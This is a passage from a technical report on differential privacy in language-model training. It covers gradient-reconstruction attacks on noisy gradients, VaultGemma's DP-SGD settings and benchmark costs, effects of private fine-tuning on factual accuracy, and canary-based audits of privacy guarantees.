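Adding noise to gradients doesn't by itself provide differential privacy. Kalikman and colleagues tested their TIGER attack on gradients from Gemma-3-4B with random noise added to every entry. They chose noise levels small enough not to hurt fine-tuning, since accuracy on a multiple-choice test hardly fell until the standard deviation exceeded 0.01. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for 16-token passages.

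| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 passage | 2 passages | 4 passages | 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 49.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored zero at every noise level, as it had with rounded gradients. A developer who tested only DAGER would have concluded that a noise level of 0.00001 was enough. TIGER also worked on longer text, scoring 91.2 on single passages of 128 tokens with noise of 0.00005.

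Kalikman and colleagues describe these as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy. But they didn't clip the gradients, so no finite ε applies to their experiments. If they had clipped each gradient to length 1, then with one passage and noise of 0.001, μ would be 1,000, and the conversion formula gives an ε of about 500,000 for a single step at δ = 10⁻⁵. Averaging eight passages would cut each one's contribution to an eighth and lower ε to about 8,000, which is still too large for a useful guarantee. More steps would raise ε. Secret random batches would hardly help, because even a one-in-a-million chance of being in the batch lowers such an ε by only about 14.

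Noise of 0.001 per entry barely hides a text's gradient, even though across 4 billion weights it forms a vector about 63 times as long as the clipped gradient. The noise points in a random direction, so it typically amounts to only 0.001 along the gradient of any particular text. Someone testing a candidate text would see its gradient stand out by 1,000 standard deviations. An ε of 2 in one step with one passage would take noise of about 2 per entry, 2,000 times TIGER's highest level. The experiments are therefore consistent with the guarantee of DP-SGD, and they show how little protection a developer gets by adding whatever noise the model can easily tolerate.

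### Language models trained with DP-SGD

Training with proper noise produces a useful model only if the batches are enormous. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, entirely with DP-SGD. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, roughly a thousand times as much text as a batch of the example model. Training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614. If *C* was 1, the noise in each entry of the average was only about 0.0000012, far less than the noise TIGER withstood. This noise still hides individual sequences because averaging also divides each one's contribution by 518,000.

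The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. The guarantee for a whole document or person can therefore be much weaker. The guarantee also depends heavily on keeping the contents of each batch secret. The 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 12.7 billion sequences, and training used each one about four times on average. If Google had logged which batches each sequence appeared in, ε would be about 25.

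Google found no memorized text when it prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, while every earlier Gemma model had memorized some. The price shows in standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
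| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training method, so the noise doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, VaultGemma's developers say it is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Applying DP-SGD only during fine-tuning would be less demanding, but they warn that it leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy may also make a model's claims less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended, then checked the claims it made when asked to write about the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6%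 at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned no new facts about these topics. When averaged by topic, the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 for these articles could be due to chance, though human raters found more unsupported claims at ε = 16.

Perplexity, the usual measure of quality, didn't reveal this problem. On science articles, the privately trained models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but still got more facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often facts appeared in the training data, and found that a privately trained model learned a fact only after it appeared several times. Under stricter guarantees, the model didn't learn the fact even at the highest frequencies they tried.

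### What auditors lose

DP-SGD hides a rare weapons manual from an auditor just as it hides a rare letter from a thief. One sequence adds at most *C* to the noisy sum along its own gradient, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σ*C*. With VaultGemma's settings, the manual's contribution to any one step would be at most 1.6 times that standard deviation, even if the auditor could subtract every other example exactly. Clipping also shortens the unusually long gradients that might have drawn an auditor's attention.

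An auditor loses much less information when many documents teach the same thing. The gradients of a thousand chemistry texts can add up to 1,000*C* if they point the same way, and noise of 0.6*C* barely changes that sum. The auditor could still use noisy batch gradients or checkpoints to estimate when the model learned the subject. The guarantee also limits how much the model can have learned from a manual that fills one sequence. A developer can't use that limit to dismiss worries about a manual that fills hundreds of sequences or appears in many copies.

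Raw gradients that an auditor recomputes from the text and a checkpoint also fall outside the guarantee, however long after training.

### Audits of the guarantee itself

A single error in how the software does clipping or sampling can invalidate a reported ε. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls such pitfalls "privacy hazards" and gives advice on them. Privacy auditors test the software by attacking it. They plant artificial texts, called canaries, in some training runs and then try to tell which runs contained them.

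Suppose the test correctly detects a canary in 300 of 1,000 runs that contained it, and wrongly reports one in 20 of 1,000 runs that didn't. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives the formula for the smallest ε consistent with these rates:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Here that is ln(0.30 / 0.02), or about 2.7. Allowing for chance in both rates lowers it to about 2.25, so a claim of ε = 2 would probably be false. A low result is much weaker evidence that a claim is true, because a better attack might have produced a higher one.

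Training a large language model 2,000 times for an audit is impractical. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces how researchers learned to plant many independent canaries in a single run, with statistics adapted to that design. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) include 3,000 canaries in the training data and hold out 3,000 similar ones. They score each canary by how much fine-tuning raised its log-probability. The auditor therefore needs both lists of canaries, as well as the models from before and after fine-tuning.

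More detailed records make the audit stronger. *Beyond Membership* (2025) got its tightest estimates by planting specially designed gradients instead of texts. Some of its measurements exceeded the reported ε, because that figure covered only adding or removing an example. The limit is roughly twice as high for an attacker who must tell apart two versions of an example, such as a letter with a positive test result and one with a negative result.

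These records need not expose anyone. Mitchell and colleagues generate their canaries without any of the private data, by prompting a language model at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. The auditor can read the canaries freely, and the developer can insert copies of them to test how well training hides repeated secrets. The developer can also compute and keep the canaries' losses, activations and gradients at every checkpoint, because these depend only on artificial text and on weights that the guarantee already covers.

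Canaries can't directly show that the developer added the right noise at every step. To check that, an auditor would have to regenerate the noise from its seed and compare the noisy sum with the raw one. The auditor and developer could do this together for a few steps in the kind of guarded data centre proposed for training transcripts, then destroy the seeds and raw sums before anything leaves.
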